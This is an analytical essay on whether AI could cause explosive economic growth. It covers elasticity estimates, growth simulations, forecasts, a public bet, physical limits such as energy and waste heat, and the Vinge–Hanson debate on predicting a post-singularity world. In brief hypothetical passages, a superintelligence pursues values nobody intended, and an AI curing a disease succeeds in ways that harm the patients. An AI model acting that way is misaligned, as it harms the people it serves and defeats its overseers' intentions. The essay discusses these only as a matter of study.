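Software accounts for about 2% of American output, so with σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. The largest gains come near the end, when going from 98% to 99% of the economy being free doubles output, as much as making the first half free does. If σ were 1 or more, even one free task would make output infinite, which is a good reason to doubt that σ is that high across the whole economy.

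The formula holds everything else fixed, so it can understate the gain when machines replace people. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) suppose that AI does all cognitive work, which they put at a third of output. With σ at 0.3, output rises by less than a fifth, but this calculation leaves the displaced workers idle. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain would be about 48%, which is still small for an unlimited supply of free cognitive work.

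### Evidence that σ is low

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus made the value of σ the central question about any such singularity. Consumers may love their iPhones, he wrote, but "they cannot eat the electronic output". He compared prices and spending in 89 categories of American consumption between 1929 and 2012. People tended to spend a smaller share of their money on the things that became cheaper fastest, as they would if σ were below 1.

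That test covers what people buy, but unlimited growth depends on how firms produce. Jones and Tonetti note that the share of American business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computers are now everywhere. Computers got cheaper faster than firms found uses for them. Most estimates of how easily capital replaces labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7. These estimates partly reflect the automation of new tasks, which σ leaves out, so Jones and Tonetti treat them as an upper limit on σ. They settle on 0.3. A later version of their paper uses 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026).

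The choice of σ matters a great deal. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), written by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, quotes the essay's calculation that replacing half of all economic inputs raises output by 19%. That is the table's figure for a σ of 0.2; at 0.5, output would double.

### What automation did after 1950

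Jones and Tonetti also measured how much past growth came from automation. In their model, a firm automates a task as soon as machines become cheaper than people. The two cost the same at that moment, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving much faster than people do.

They asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. By its estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Firms therefore automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. On average, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950 but machines had still improved at the same pace, at least 87%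 of the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement", and the results depend heavily on it. If the true rate of automation was half the estimate, the lower limit on the gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The finding that freezing automation would have eliminated most of the growth is less sensitive to changes in σ, since the share eliminated is still 57% when σ is 0.1.

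### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti simulate the future as a loop in which part of output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They run the loop at two speeds.

In the slower version, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950. Growth per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with no acceleration. In the faster version, machines throughout the economy improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In slides from May 2026, Jones updates the faster version, and growth reaches 13% by 2040.

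A single number explains most of the difference:

Φ ≈ (h + x/(1 − σ))/g

Here h is how fast people improve at their tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. The share of remaining human tasks that firms automate each year is x, and g is the starting growth rate of total output, 3%. Φ plays the same role as γ in Aghion and colleagues' model, so growth is singular if Φ is above 1. With σ at 0.3, Φ is just under 1 if x is 1.7%, and about 2 if x is 4%, as in the computer industry. Even at 4%, the explosion takes about forty years, because the economy has to automate its weak links first.

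The simulations also show what happens if 5% of tasks always need people and everything else becomes free. With σ at 0.3, output rises about 3.6-fold, and growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at those last tasks. In the slower version of the model, the path that ends in an explosion and the path that ends in near-stagnation look the same for 75 years, so nobody could tell during that time which one the economy was on.

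### How long the last tasks might take

Jones expects the last tasks to be automated slowly. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more. In slides from February 2026, Jones explains that reading scans is only part of their job. When machines take over some of a worker's tasks, the others can become more valuable. Another example is self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after the American defence research agency DARPA held races for them.

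Organisations may be slower still. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Electricity is the usual precedent. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Rinehart (2026) cites the economic historian Paul David, who found that American factories did not finish switching to electric power until the 1940s. Owners had to redesign buildings and working routines as well as buy motors.

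Others expect the last tasks to be automated much faster. Bayesian Investor, an investor's blog, accepts most of the model but predicts that robots will match people at general physical work around 2030, and that the economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040. The historical data can't rule this out, since they end in 2023 at the latest, before AI had much effect. But to leave people with only 1% of tasks by 2033, firms would have to automate about a quarter of the remaining human tasks every year, compared with less than 2% a year since 1950.

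A better reply is that no earlier technology could do every task. The formula predicts only a small gain when a few tasks become nearly free, so both sides should expect computers to have had a modest effect. That effect is weak evidence about a machine that can learn the next task once the previous one is cheap. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, suggests adding to the model a stock of AI workers, or "digital labor", that grows with investment and could directly relieve the shortage of people. If those workers could do everything, σ would no longer determine how much human labour limits output, but it would still matter for anything else in short supply, such as land or energy.

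Firms can also reorganise production around a slow step. Coey points out that in Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas spread across all tasks alike, whereas real inventors have the most to gain from working on the bottleneck. Inventors also don't need to build a machine that copies the worker. Jones and Tonetti describe how farmers first tilled soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Coey adds that people and machines often do a task together, in which case better machines make the people at the bottleneck more productive.

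This is harder for tasks that people value because another person does them. Jones and Tonetti's examples of slow tasks include professional sport, running a kindergarten and comforting a confused patient with dementia at night. Spending on such tasks could come to dominate the economy and hold down measured growth. But robot factories don't need these services to make more robots, so physical output could still grow as fast as Binder calculated.

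Nobody knows how many tasks are very hard to automate, and theory alone can't settle the question. Korinek and Suh (2024) model work as a range of tasks from simple to complex, with machines gradually taking over the more complex ones. If there are enough extremely complex tasks, people always have work and wages may rise forever. But if complexity has an upper limit, machines eventually automate every task.

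### Signs of an approaching singularity

Nordhaus proposed six tests of whether an economic singularity is coming. If machines were replacing labour everywhere, productivity should grow faster and faster, and the owners of capital should receive a growing share of income. He concluded that the singularity was not near. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab has since built a tracker that updates three of the tests and adds others. The table compares Nordhaus's results, as summarised in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?*, with those in the lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026).

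| Sign | Nordhaus's result | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | Rising, but about a century away | Still rising on its old trend |
| Computers and software dominate the capital stock | Rising, but more than a century away | Computing equipment's share is back to its level in the early 2000s, and software's share is rising |
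| Capital grows faster than output | It was growing slightly more slowly | Left out |

The Stanford researchers left out the last sign, the ratio of capital to output, because it could rise or fall. It would rise if firms built up computers long before these raised output much, but in a fully automated economy each machine would probably produce more, so the ratio would fall. They also left out the ease of replacing labour with capital and the growth that official statistics miss, because both are hard to measure.

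In July, six of the tracker's twelve indicators were neutral, four gave mild evidence of a transformation and two gave strong evidence. The researchers saw "no decisive evidence" overall. The two strong results were for capital's share of income and for the share of software and research in business assets. They seem less impressive because the tracker compares each indicator with its 2010 level, so one that only continues an old upward trend can count as strong evidence.

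### Forecasts from 0.1% to 30% a year

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to American productivity growth over a decade. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his data and got 0.7 points. Goldman Sachs expects 1.5 points. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) cites scenarios by Anton Korinek in which output grows by 18% a year, and other forecasts in which AI adds as much as 30%. Acemoglu's and Korinek's annual figures differ more than 200-fold. The article gives the gap as 25-fold because it compares Acemoglu's total for ten years with Korinek's figure for one. Korinek's scenarios show what could follow if AI learned to do everything, while Acemoglu assumes that it won't.

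Most forecasters are much closer to the low end. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, forecasters with good records and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to be growing by 2.5% a year, compared with official and private forecasts of about 2%. Even if AI came to surpass people at many mental and physical tasks, the experts expected growth of only about 4%.

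Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, not about how soon it would arrive. Impressive new AI systems may therefore do little to resolve the disagreement. Someone who believes that slow tasks will hold back the whole economy can see AI prove famous theorems and still expect 4% growth.

### The bet of August 2026

In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet the economist Benjamin Moll and one other that American real GDP per person would rise by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) reproduces the terms. MacAskill's side staked $60,000, including $10,000 of his own, against $240,000 from Moll's side. The 15% is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession would not count.

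With σ at 0.3, the weak-link formula gives a 15% rise in output if tasks that take up 28% of all spending become free within a year. The United States last grew that fast when it mobilised for the Second World War. Even the faster of Jones and Tonetti's simulations doesn't reach that rate by 2033, so MacAskill's side is right only if the weak links stop limiting growth sooner than in either version of the model.

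At odds of 4 to 1, MacAskill's side breaks even if its chance of winning is 20%. The bet suggests that one side puts the chance above 20% and the other below. The true break-even chance may be higher, because $240,000 would matter less to the winners in a country that was rapidly getting richer. If each dollar were worth half as much to everyone in that case, it would be 33%. People also make public bets to draw attention to an argument, so the odds are only a rough guide to what they believe.

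Clear evidence may come late. If the growth rate doubled every year from 2%, it would be only about 4% in 2031, then 8% in 2032 and 16% in 2033. If it doubled every two years, it would have to reach 4% by 2029 to get to 16% in 2033. If growth is still near 2% in 2031, a win for MacAskill's side will be very unlikely, but growth near 2% today is weak evidence against it.

Other signs could appear sooner. AI Frontiers suggests watching wages. If copywriters' pay falls while nurses and teachers keep theirs, AI is probably automating only the easier tasks. If the gaps between occupations narrow faster than retraining could explain, AI is probably automating the harder tasks too. Real interest rates should also rise if people expect to be much richer soon, because they would have less reason to save. In July 2026 these rates were somewhat high, but still within their historical range.

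The most direct early sign would come from the industries that make machines. The Stanford tracker estimates how much of each dollar spent on electronics goes to owners of capital and how much goes to workers, counting the whole supply chain. If capital's share reached 100%, machines would be making machines without people. So far, that share has stayed flat or fallen slightly.

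## How large growth could become before physical limits stop it

Machines that build more machines still need energy and matter, so growth would eventually have to stop, however fast it became. Energy is easier to measure than matter.

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules (6 × 10²⁰ joules), an average of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. Sunlight carries 1,360 watts per square metre at the top of the atmosphere, and Earth intercepts it over a disc of about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so the planet receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. Multiplying the same intensity by the area of a sphere with the radius of Earth's orbit gives the Sun's total output, about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts.

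The sunlight reaching Earth carries about 9,000 times as much power as humanity uses, and the Sun's total output is about 20 trillion times as much. If today's 8.3 billion people divided that output equally, each would have over 2,000 times as much power as all of humanity uses now.

Energy use that grows at a steady rate r multiplies by a factor F in ln F / ln(1 + r) years:

| Growth in energy use | Years to match the sunlight reaching Earth | Years to match the Sun's whole output |
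|---|---|---|
| 1.7% a year (the rate in 2025) | 540 | 1,800 |
| 3% a year | 310 | 1,040 |
| 30% a year | 35 | 117 |
| Doubling every year | 13 | 44 |

The results aren't sensitive to errors in the inputs. A tenfold error in the estimate of present energy use would move the dates by 78 years at 3% growth, and by a little over three years if use doubled every year.

By Hanson's figures, world output has doubled about 26 times since the first human foragers. If output and energy use rose together, the Sun could support 44 more doublings, so future growth could dwarf all growth so far. Output may be able to grow even further, because people keep producing more with each unit of energy. The Energy Institute reports that over the past 75 years energy use grew six-fold while the world economy grew 14-fold.

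*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) describes the Sun's output as part of a "luminosity limit", which no civilisation can fully reach because every energy conversion loses some useful energy. The paper also considers how a civilisation could exceed this limit by pulling matter off a star and dropping it onto a white dwarf, neutron star or black hole, which would release energy much faster than the star shines. Energy use would still be limited, because the matter would eventually run out.

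### Waste heat

Earth would become too hot long before energy use matched the sunlight reaching it. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it powers a lamp, a car or a computer. Earth can shed the extra heat only by warming until it radiates more into space.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use a simple energy balance to estimate the warming. With Earth's values filled in, it is

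ΔT/T₀ = (1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1

Here T₀ is Earth's average temperature, 288 kelvin (15°C), and ΔT is the warming. Q is the waste heat in watts per square metre of the planet's surface, and 238 is the sunlight each square metre absorbs on average. Q is now about 0.04, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse gases people have added to the air.

Energy use would have to reach about 550 times today's level to warm the planet by 6°C. That is nine doublings, or about 210 years at 3% growth. Balbi and Lingam cite ecological models in which rapid warming of this size might collapse biodiversity worldwide. After about three more doublings, the warming would reach 42°C and the planet could begin to lose its water.

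Solar power would reduce the added heat, because sunlight that falls on a dark surface turns into heat whether or not a panel collects it. Panels add heat mainly by absorbing light that the ground or clouds would have reflected. At best, the added heat is about 30% of the power produced, which delays the heat problem by only about 40 years at 3% growth.

Better energy efficiency could delay the limit from waste heat much longer if growth stayed slow. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, found that output per unit of energy rose by 1.2% a year between 1965 and 2020. If that continued, population stayed level and income per person kept growing at its recent 1.7% a year, energy use would rise by about 0.5% a year and Earth would stay habitable for another 1,500 to 2,000 years. In their fuller model, which includes innovation, waste heat either stops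 growth within a few hundred years or never does, depending on which plausible assumptions are used.

Gains of 1.2% a year would hardly matter in a growth explosion. If physical output doubled every year, which Binder calculated a fully automated economy could achieve, and energy use kept pace, waste heat would warm the planet by 6°C in about nine years. Industry would have to become far more efficient, slow down or leave the planet. Abbot and Malani note that moving power generation or industry into space might avoid the problem even if people stayed on Earth. The Sun's output would still limit growth within the solar system.

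### More than a world economy for every atom

Matter sets a much looser limit than energy, but growth could still reach it soon by historical standards. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky supposes that the world economy keeps growing by 2% a year. At that rate, it would double every 35 years and be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size after 8,200 years. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time without going faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support more than today's world economy.

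Hanson had made the argument earlier, assuming faster growth. In a passage quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth*, he supposes that the economy doubles every 15 years for ten thousand years, which would multiply it by 10²⁰⁰. The solar system has only about 10⁵⁷ atoms, and at Hanson's pace the economy would grow by a factor of 10⁵⁷ in under 3,000 years.

Farming is more than 8,200 years old, so growth of even 2% a year can last for only a small part of human history. Karnofsky sees three ways for it to end:

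- **Stagnation**: growth slows down and eventually stops.
- **Explosion**: growth speeds up until it runs into the limits. An economy that doubled every year could continue for at most about 250 years, and one that doubled every month for about 20.
- **Collapse**: a catastrophe destroys so much that growth never returns to today's rate.

The arithmetic doesn't show which of the three outcomes is most likely. Growth could fade from now on. If the growth rate started at 2% and halved every century, the economy would level off at about 18 times its present size without reaching any physical limit. Karnofsky thinks stagnation is not the most likely outcome because growth accelerated for so long in the past, so this part of his case depends on the strength of the historical record.

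The argument also gives little help in predicting when growth will change. Some readers responded that they would start worrying in a few thousand years. Karnofsky answered in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* that he tries to look at history like an observer who is billions of years old. To such an observer, growth at today's rate has only just begun. This is a good reason not to treat 2% growth as the natural state of the world, but it doesn't show that the change will come soon. If growth at this rate were equally likely to end in any of the next 82 centuries, the chance of it ending in this one would be just over 1%. A higher estimate needs other evidence, such as what AI can do.

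### Whether value needs matter

An obvious objection is that the value of what people produce might keep growing even after their use of energy and matter stops growing. Counselling and works of art can be worth a great deal without using much material, and television lets millions of people watch a play that needs only one stage.

The physicist Thomas Murphy argues in *Limits to economic growth* that the economy could not keep growing for long after the production of physical goods stopped growing. If physical goods make up half the economy at that point, and the whole economy still grows tenfold every century, they will be 5% of the economy after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food and energy would cost almost nothing compared with people's incomes. Murphy thinks this is absurd, because one person could buy up the entire supply and raise the price.

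That last step is weak, because air is also essential and limited, yet it is free and nobody has cornered the market in it. But Murphy's conclusion still holds if food and energy are weak links, because even free and unlimited services would then raise total output by only a limited amount. The argument fails if people can substitute services for goods easily enough.

Efficiency gains can't sustain growth indefinitely either, at least for ordinary physical jobs. Murphy points out that electric motors already turn 80–90% of their energy into motion, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical efficiency limit for white light.

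In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky grants that endless growth in value is "possible in theory" but tries to show how strange it would be. He imagines that the best second of a person's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and that for every atom in the galaxy, one person enjoys a whole year of such seconds. Growth of 2% a year would produce that much value in about 9,150 years. After another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to be about 20 billion times better still. Karnofsky thinks that beings who understood value well enough to attempt this would quickly arrange matter in the best possible way and approach a limit, instead of improving it by 2% a year for thousands of years.

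This reply is convincing if 2% growth means 2% more of everything people value, which Karnofsky says is his assumption. GDP doesn't measure that. Statisticians compare each year with the one before, using recent prices, and multiply the yearly changes together. Thousands of small improvements could therefore multiply measured GDP by 10⁷⁰ even if nobody would judge the last year to be 10⁷⁰ times as good as the first. So physical limits cap steel, computing and energy, but they may not cap measured GDP.

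### Why expansion into space is slow

Spreading to other stars would raise the limits on energy and matter, but it can't sustain exponential growth. Ships that leave the solar system in every direction at a constant speed v reach everything within a distance vt after t years. The volume of that sphere is

V = (4/3)π(vt)³

If stars are spread evenly and ships travel outward at a constant speed, the resources within reach grow with the cube of time. Whatever that speed is, their annual growth rate is 3/t, where t is the number of years since expansion began. The rate is 3% after a century, 0.3% after a thousand years and 0.03% after ten thousand. After 150 years, even an economy growing by 2% a year would be growing faster than the resources within reach. The galaxy is a fairly thin disc, so growth would slow further once the ships had reached its upper and lower edges.

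An economy that doubled every year would use the Sun's whole output in year 44, then need a second star like the Sun in year 45 and two more in year 46. It could not reach them in time, because the nearest other star is more than four light years away. In Murphy's version, where energy use grows by 2.3% a year, humanity would need the output of every star in the Milky Way about 1,100 years after it began using all of the Sun's, but light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

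### Where intelligence might level off

Energy and matter limit how many machines there can be, but an intelligence explosion could stop for other reasons. Ord lists several ceilings, and some of them may be much lower than the limits set by the Sun:

- **Training data**: the available data contain little about many subjects, especially skills that people can't put into words and knowledge that depends on context. A very intelligent system might be unable to learn these skills.
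- **Algorithms**: even the best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than the best possible program running on the same computers.
- **Hardware**: even a perfect silicon chip may do far less computing than physics allows with the same resources.
- **Resources**: with the best algorithms and hardware, a system in the solar system would still have the energy of only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars.
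- **Intelligence itself**: a perfect reasoner would still need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game that was stacked against it, and might be unable to predict chaotic events.

The last limit, on prediction, is easiest to see in weather forecasting. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would then extend the forecast by only about 20 days, however intelligent the forecaster.

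Ord adds that progress might stop below all of these ceilings because of some weakness in the AI system that started the process, or because the systems became too complex to improve. Different intelligence explosions could therefore end at different levels, and he warns against assuming the result would be all-knowing or perfectly rational. Unlike the other ceilings, those on algorithms and hardware can be raised if researchers replace neural networks or silicon with something better, so an explosion that stalled at one of these could start again after a discovery.

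### How fast and how far

The speed of growth and the level at which it stops are separate questions. The table shows three quantities that all start at 1 and follow S-curves, like the one Ord expects at the end of an intelligence explosion:

| Year | Doubles yearly at first, ceiling of 1,000 | Doubles yearly at first, ceiling of 10 trillion | Grows 3% a year at first, ceiling of 10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
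| 5 | 31 | 32 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,024 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 999 | about 1 million | 1.8 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 9.9 trillion | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 trillion | about 4 trillion |

The first two quantities are almost equal for five years, although one eventually becomes 10 billion times as large as the other. The third looks unimpressive for a lifetime but overtakes the first after about 230 years. In the first two cases, people would get little warning that growth was about to slow. The growth rate stays within 10% of its maximum until the quantity reaches a tenth of its ceiling, then falls to half its maximum about three years later.

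A forecast of rapid growth may therefore require only a small fraction of the growth that physics allows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. At 2% a year, a century of economic growth multiplies output about sevenfold, which is less than three doublings. Energy use could double three times before waste heat warmed Earth by a tenth of a degree.

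## Whether the world after a singularity can be predicted

Physical limits cap how far growth could go, but they don't determine what anyone would do with so much energy and intelligence. In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers had been the first to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but now even their most careful extrapolations led to a future they couldn't know, and it would arrive soon. Even empires within the solar system seemed to belong to a time after humans.

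On a strong version of the claim that a singularity makes the future unpredictable, nobody can know anything about the world after it. Vinge defended a milder version in 1998, in which progress would only become harder to understand than it was in the past.

The strong version of the claim that the world after a singularity is unpredictable rests mainly on a comparison with goldfish. In a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), Vinge said that a goldfish could not understand what he and Orban were doing that afternoon. More time or more facts would not help the goldfish. If people stood in the same relation to superhuman minds, no amount of research would let them predict the world after a singularity.

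### Chess moves and chess results

Another argument for the strong claim uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. As Yudkowsky (2007) puts it, you would have to play at Deep Blue's level to know where it would move, because anyone who always knew could make the same moves. By the same reasoning, nobody could foresee everything a superhuman mind would do without being at least as intelligent.

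*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a proof by contradiction that people can't precisely and consistently predict a superintelligence's specific actions. A person who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as it is, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence. The proof doesn't rule out forecasts that are better than chance.

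People may still be able to forecast the results of a smarter mind's actions when they can't predict the actions themselves. Suppose a chess program's rating is 800 points above yours. You will often guess its next move wrongly, but you can confidently expect it to score about 99 points in 100 games against you. If the program improves, you will probably get worse at guessing its moves but better at guessing the result. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes this point about Deep Blue, and LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* concludes that people are not helpless when they reason about smarter minds.

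Predicting the outcome is easier in chess than it would be with a superintelligence, because Deep Blue's programmers chose its goal and a game of chess can end in only three ways. LessWrong's *event horizon thesis* therefore limits the reply to cases where people can predict a superintelligence's goals. Even then, a system that set out to cure a disease might succeed in thousands of ways, some of them terrible for the patients, so people could correctly predict that it would succeed without knowing whether it would harm the patients.

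People could still infer something about a mind whose goals they didn't know. Yampolskiy quotes an example from Arbital in which explorers find a giant alien machine. They could guess that its pipes are made of hard metal to keep their shape, and that its superconducting cables carry electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity is for. Almost any goal takes energy, so it is fairly safe to predict that superhuman minds will gather it.

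### Hanson's fog

Hanson thought the goldfish comparison failed because goldfish seem unable to think abstractly at all. Theories of language and computation distinguish sharply between narrow systems and general ones, which can express a wide range of ideas and eventually compute a huge range of results. Humans already have general minds. A more capable mind would also be general, and people could at least understand what kind of mind it was. Hanson added that groups of people already manage systems too complex for any one member to understand.

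Hanson (1998), in *Incomprehensible Minds*, suggested using the sciences of mind to imagine "a zoo of possible minds", then asking which kinds people would want to build and which would win out. He expected predictions to fade into "a fog of possibilities", as they usually do, rather than becoming impossible beyond some point.

This is a good reply to the goldfish comparison, but eventually understanding something is different from predicting it. Hanson was confident about what people could work out "given enough of us and enough time". If people needed ten years to understand each new technology and superhuman minds replaced it every year, people would eventually understand each one, but they would always be ten technologies behind.

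Hal Finney, a programmer who joined the email discussion, doubted that the comparison worked even for insects. A butterfly has no idea what a person is, but it treats people as large animals to avoid, which usually works. Fleas and ants thrive around humans with equally simple models. People might likewise predict the few things about superhuman minds that matter most to them. But a butterfly's model doesn't cover a farmer who ploughs up its meadow, and people would most want to foresee the equivalent surprise from superhuman minds.

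### Rivals, values and the laws of physics

Bostrom, who had listed unpredictability as only one of three meanings of "singularity", gave three examples of what people might predict:

- **Competition**: if many independent agents compete, economics should predict some of their behaviour.
- **Values**: people will create the new minds, or become them, so they should be able to influence what those minds value. With advanced technology, the minds could then make the world fit their values.
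- **Expansion**: a superintelligence would spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

Competition helps with prediction only if there are rivals, and Bostrom suspected there might be none. If one mind dominated, the outcome would depend on its values. Bostrom thought that only a few values were likely to prevail, and that each would set history on a "track" towards a world containing as much of that value as possible. He allowed that a serious mistake could give a superintelligence values nobody intended, such as turning the universe into park benches. Even without a mistake, people might not be able to predict what the final world would look like. They could know that a superintelligence aimed to maximize pleasure without knowing which arrangement of matter produces the most.

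Bostrom's forecast about space conflicts with one of Vinge's own ideas. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why people see no sign of alien civilisations, and Vinge had suggested that those beyond a singularity might be too strange to interact with. If Bostrom is right, they should be easy to notice, since some would probably have reached Earth by now if singularities were common. The lack of any sign of them therefore suggests either that singularities are rare or that Bostrom's forecast is wrong. In his replies, Vinge granted that self-destruction would explain this lack better than a singularity would.

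Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, used "prediction" to mean any judgment that some futures are more likely than others. For example, nobody could be certain who would win the American presidential election of 1996, but forecasters could reasonably give Bill Clinton a very high chance of beating Bob Dole. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Nielsen called it "ridiculous" to claim that people can make no useful predictions about a world dominated by AI.

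Nielsen's method was to rule out possibilities. Special relativity implies that anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send them into the past, so such signals are very probably impossible for any mind. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only physics known since the 1920s. People can therefore discover new limits on future technology without new physics and without knowing what the technology will be.

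The theory of computation also sets limits. In a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, a short description specifies an enormous circuit, and the task is to find the circuit's output. A description of 300 bits can specify about 10⁹⁰ logic gates, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary program can solve every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the description's length. The same limit would apply to a superintelligence running on ordinary computers.

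These exclusions are the most reliable predictions in the debate, but they don't settle most of what people care about. Relativity would hold whether humans flourished or went extinct. Nielsen wasn't sure that anyone could say much about future social, political or economic institutions.

The exclusions also assume that today's physics is roughly right. Yampolskiy quotes the objection that people in the tenth century couldn't have anticipated the twentieth, so it would be surprising if ours were the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. This justifies some doubt, but experiments have tested relativity far more severely than anyone in the tenth century could test their physics. The absence of alien visitors is also weak evidence that nothing can travel faster than light, because it would be even harder to explain if something could.

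### What Vinge gave up and what he kept

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he defended only the mild one, which he called "still very credible". He also wrote that he had found a more "level-headed view" increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years. He imagined a superhuman mind whose conscious part was no deeper than a person's, but whose intuition was extraordinarily good because a vast organisation beneath it did most of the thinking. People might understand such a mind about as well as they understand a colleague whose hunches are always right.

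Vinge made a smaller concession to Nielsen. He had once suggested that any goal people could state and objectively measure might be attainable after a singularity, but he now agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that were unattainable.

Hanson was mostly satisfied, and on 7 September 1998 he accepted the phrase "qualitatively less understandable" and wrote that the main remaining dispute was about timing. Most thoughtful people would agree that the world a billion years from now is very hard to imagine, but Vinge expected a change of that size within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

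Timing also determines how much the difference between fog and a wall matters in practice. Suppose forecasters can usefully predict about twenty years' worth of change at today's pace. If change became ten times as fast, they could predict only two years ahead, and if it became a thousand times as fast, about a week. The difference would then hardly matter to someone choosing a career, because a week of foresight would be too short to help in either case.

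Vinge retreated only partly. Ten years later he told Orban that he was probably "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people, comparing the singularity to the boundary of a black hole. But he added that the point might be moot if people became smarter along the way. Moravec had made much the same point to him in 1982, accepting Vinge's argument but not the word "singularity", because participants would find the transition smooth. Moravec intended to "ride that curve".

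Vinge already answered a similar point in the 1998 email discussion. He compared the change to an embryo of a few cells growing into a child. The child can understand its world, but that doesn't help the embryo understand it. Moravec may therefore be right about the people who go through the change, but his point doesn't help anyone make a forecast now.

### Choosing a route without seeing the end

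Bostrom also objected that the strong claim would leave people with no reason to try to make a singularity go well. Suppose a government must choose between a careful AI project and a reckless one. If nothing can be known about the world after a singularity, the government has no reason to think either project is more likely to lead to a good outcome. It could choose between them only on nearer-term grounds, such as cost.

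This doesn't prove the strong claim false, because a claim can be true and still be useless for making decisions. But anyone who accepts it must give up a lot, including any forecast that a singularity will be wonderful or terrible. Very little knowledge would also be enough to restore a reason for choosing. If the careful project raised everyone's chance of survival from 50% to 51%, it would save, on average, 83 million of today's 8.3 billion people.

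Vinge thought people had reasons to prefer some ways of starting a singularity to others. He wrote in his 1993 essay that "we have the freedom to establish initial conditions" and to make things happen in ways "less inimical than others". He compared this to starting an avalanche, and admitted that the right nudge might not be clear. Even if nothing about the world after a singularity can be predicted, people could still influence it, just as a skier who can't see the valley can set off an avalanche. But they couldn't deliberately choose the less harmful outcome without some idea of what their actions would lead to.

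Vinge's essay also predicts what superhuman minds would be like. They would exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. These forecasts, like his hope that people can choose better starting conditions, make sense only if something about the world after a singularity can be predicted.

Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block, and that many of Vinge's admirers rebuked people who tried to think past it. He asked Vinge to rebuke those admirers. Vinge replied that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that if the transition was slow, such speculation would be "a matter of life and death".

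### Forecasts that survive rapid growth

A forecast is more likely to survive rapid growth if it doesn't depend on who is doing the thinking or how fast they think.

| Kind of forecast | Example | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | A message to the nearest other star takes more than four years | Yes, if present physics is right |
| Mathematical limits | No program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop | Yes |
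| Results, given a known goal | The best chess program beats every human player | Yes, while the goal stays the same |
| Effects of competition | Rival makers of the same machine sell it for little more than it costs them | Only while there are rivals |
| Exact methods | The design of the best power station in 2100 | No |
| Dates from present trends | The price of a computer chip in 2099 | No |
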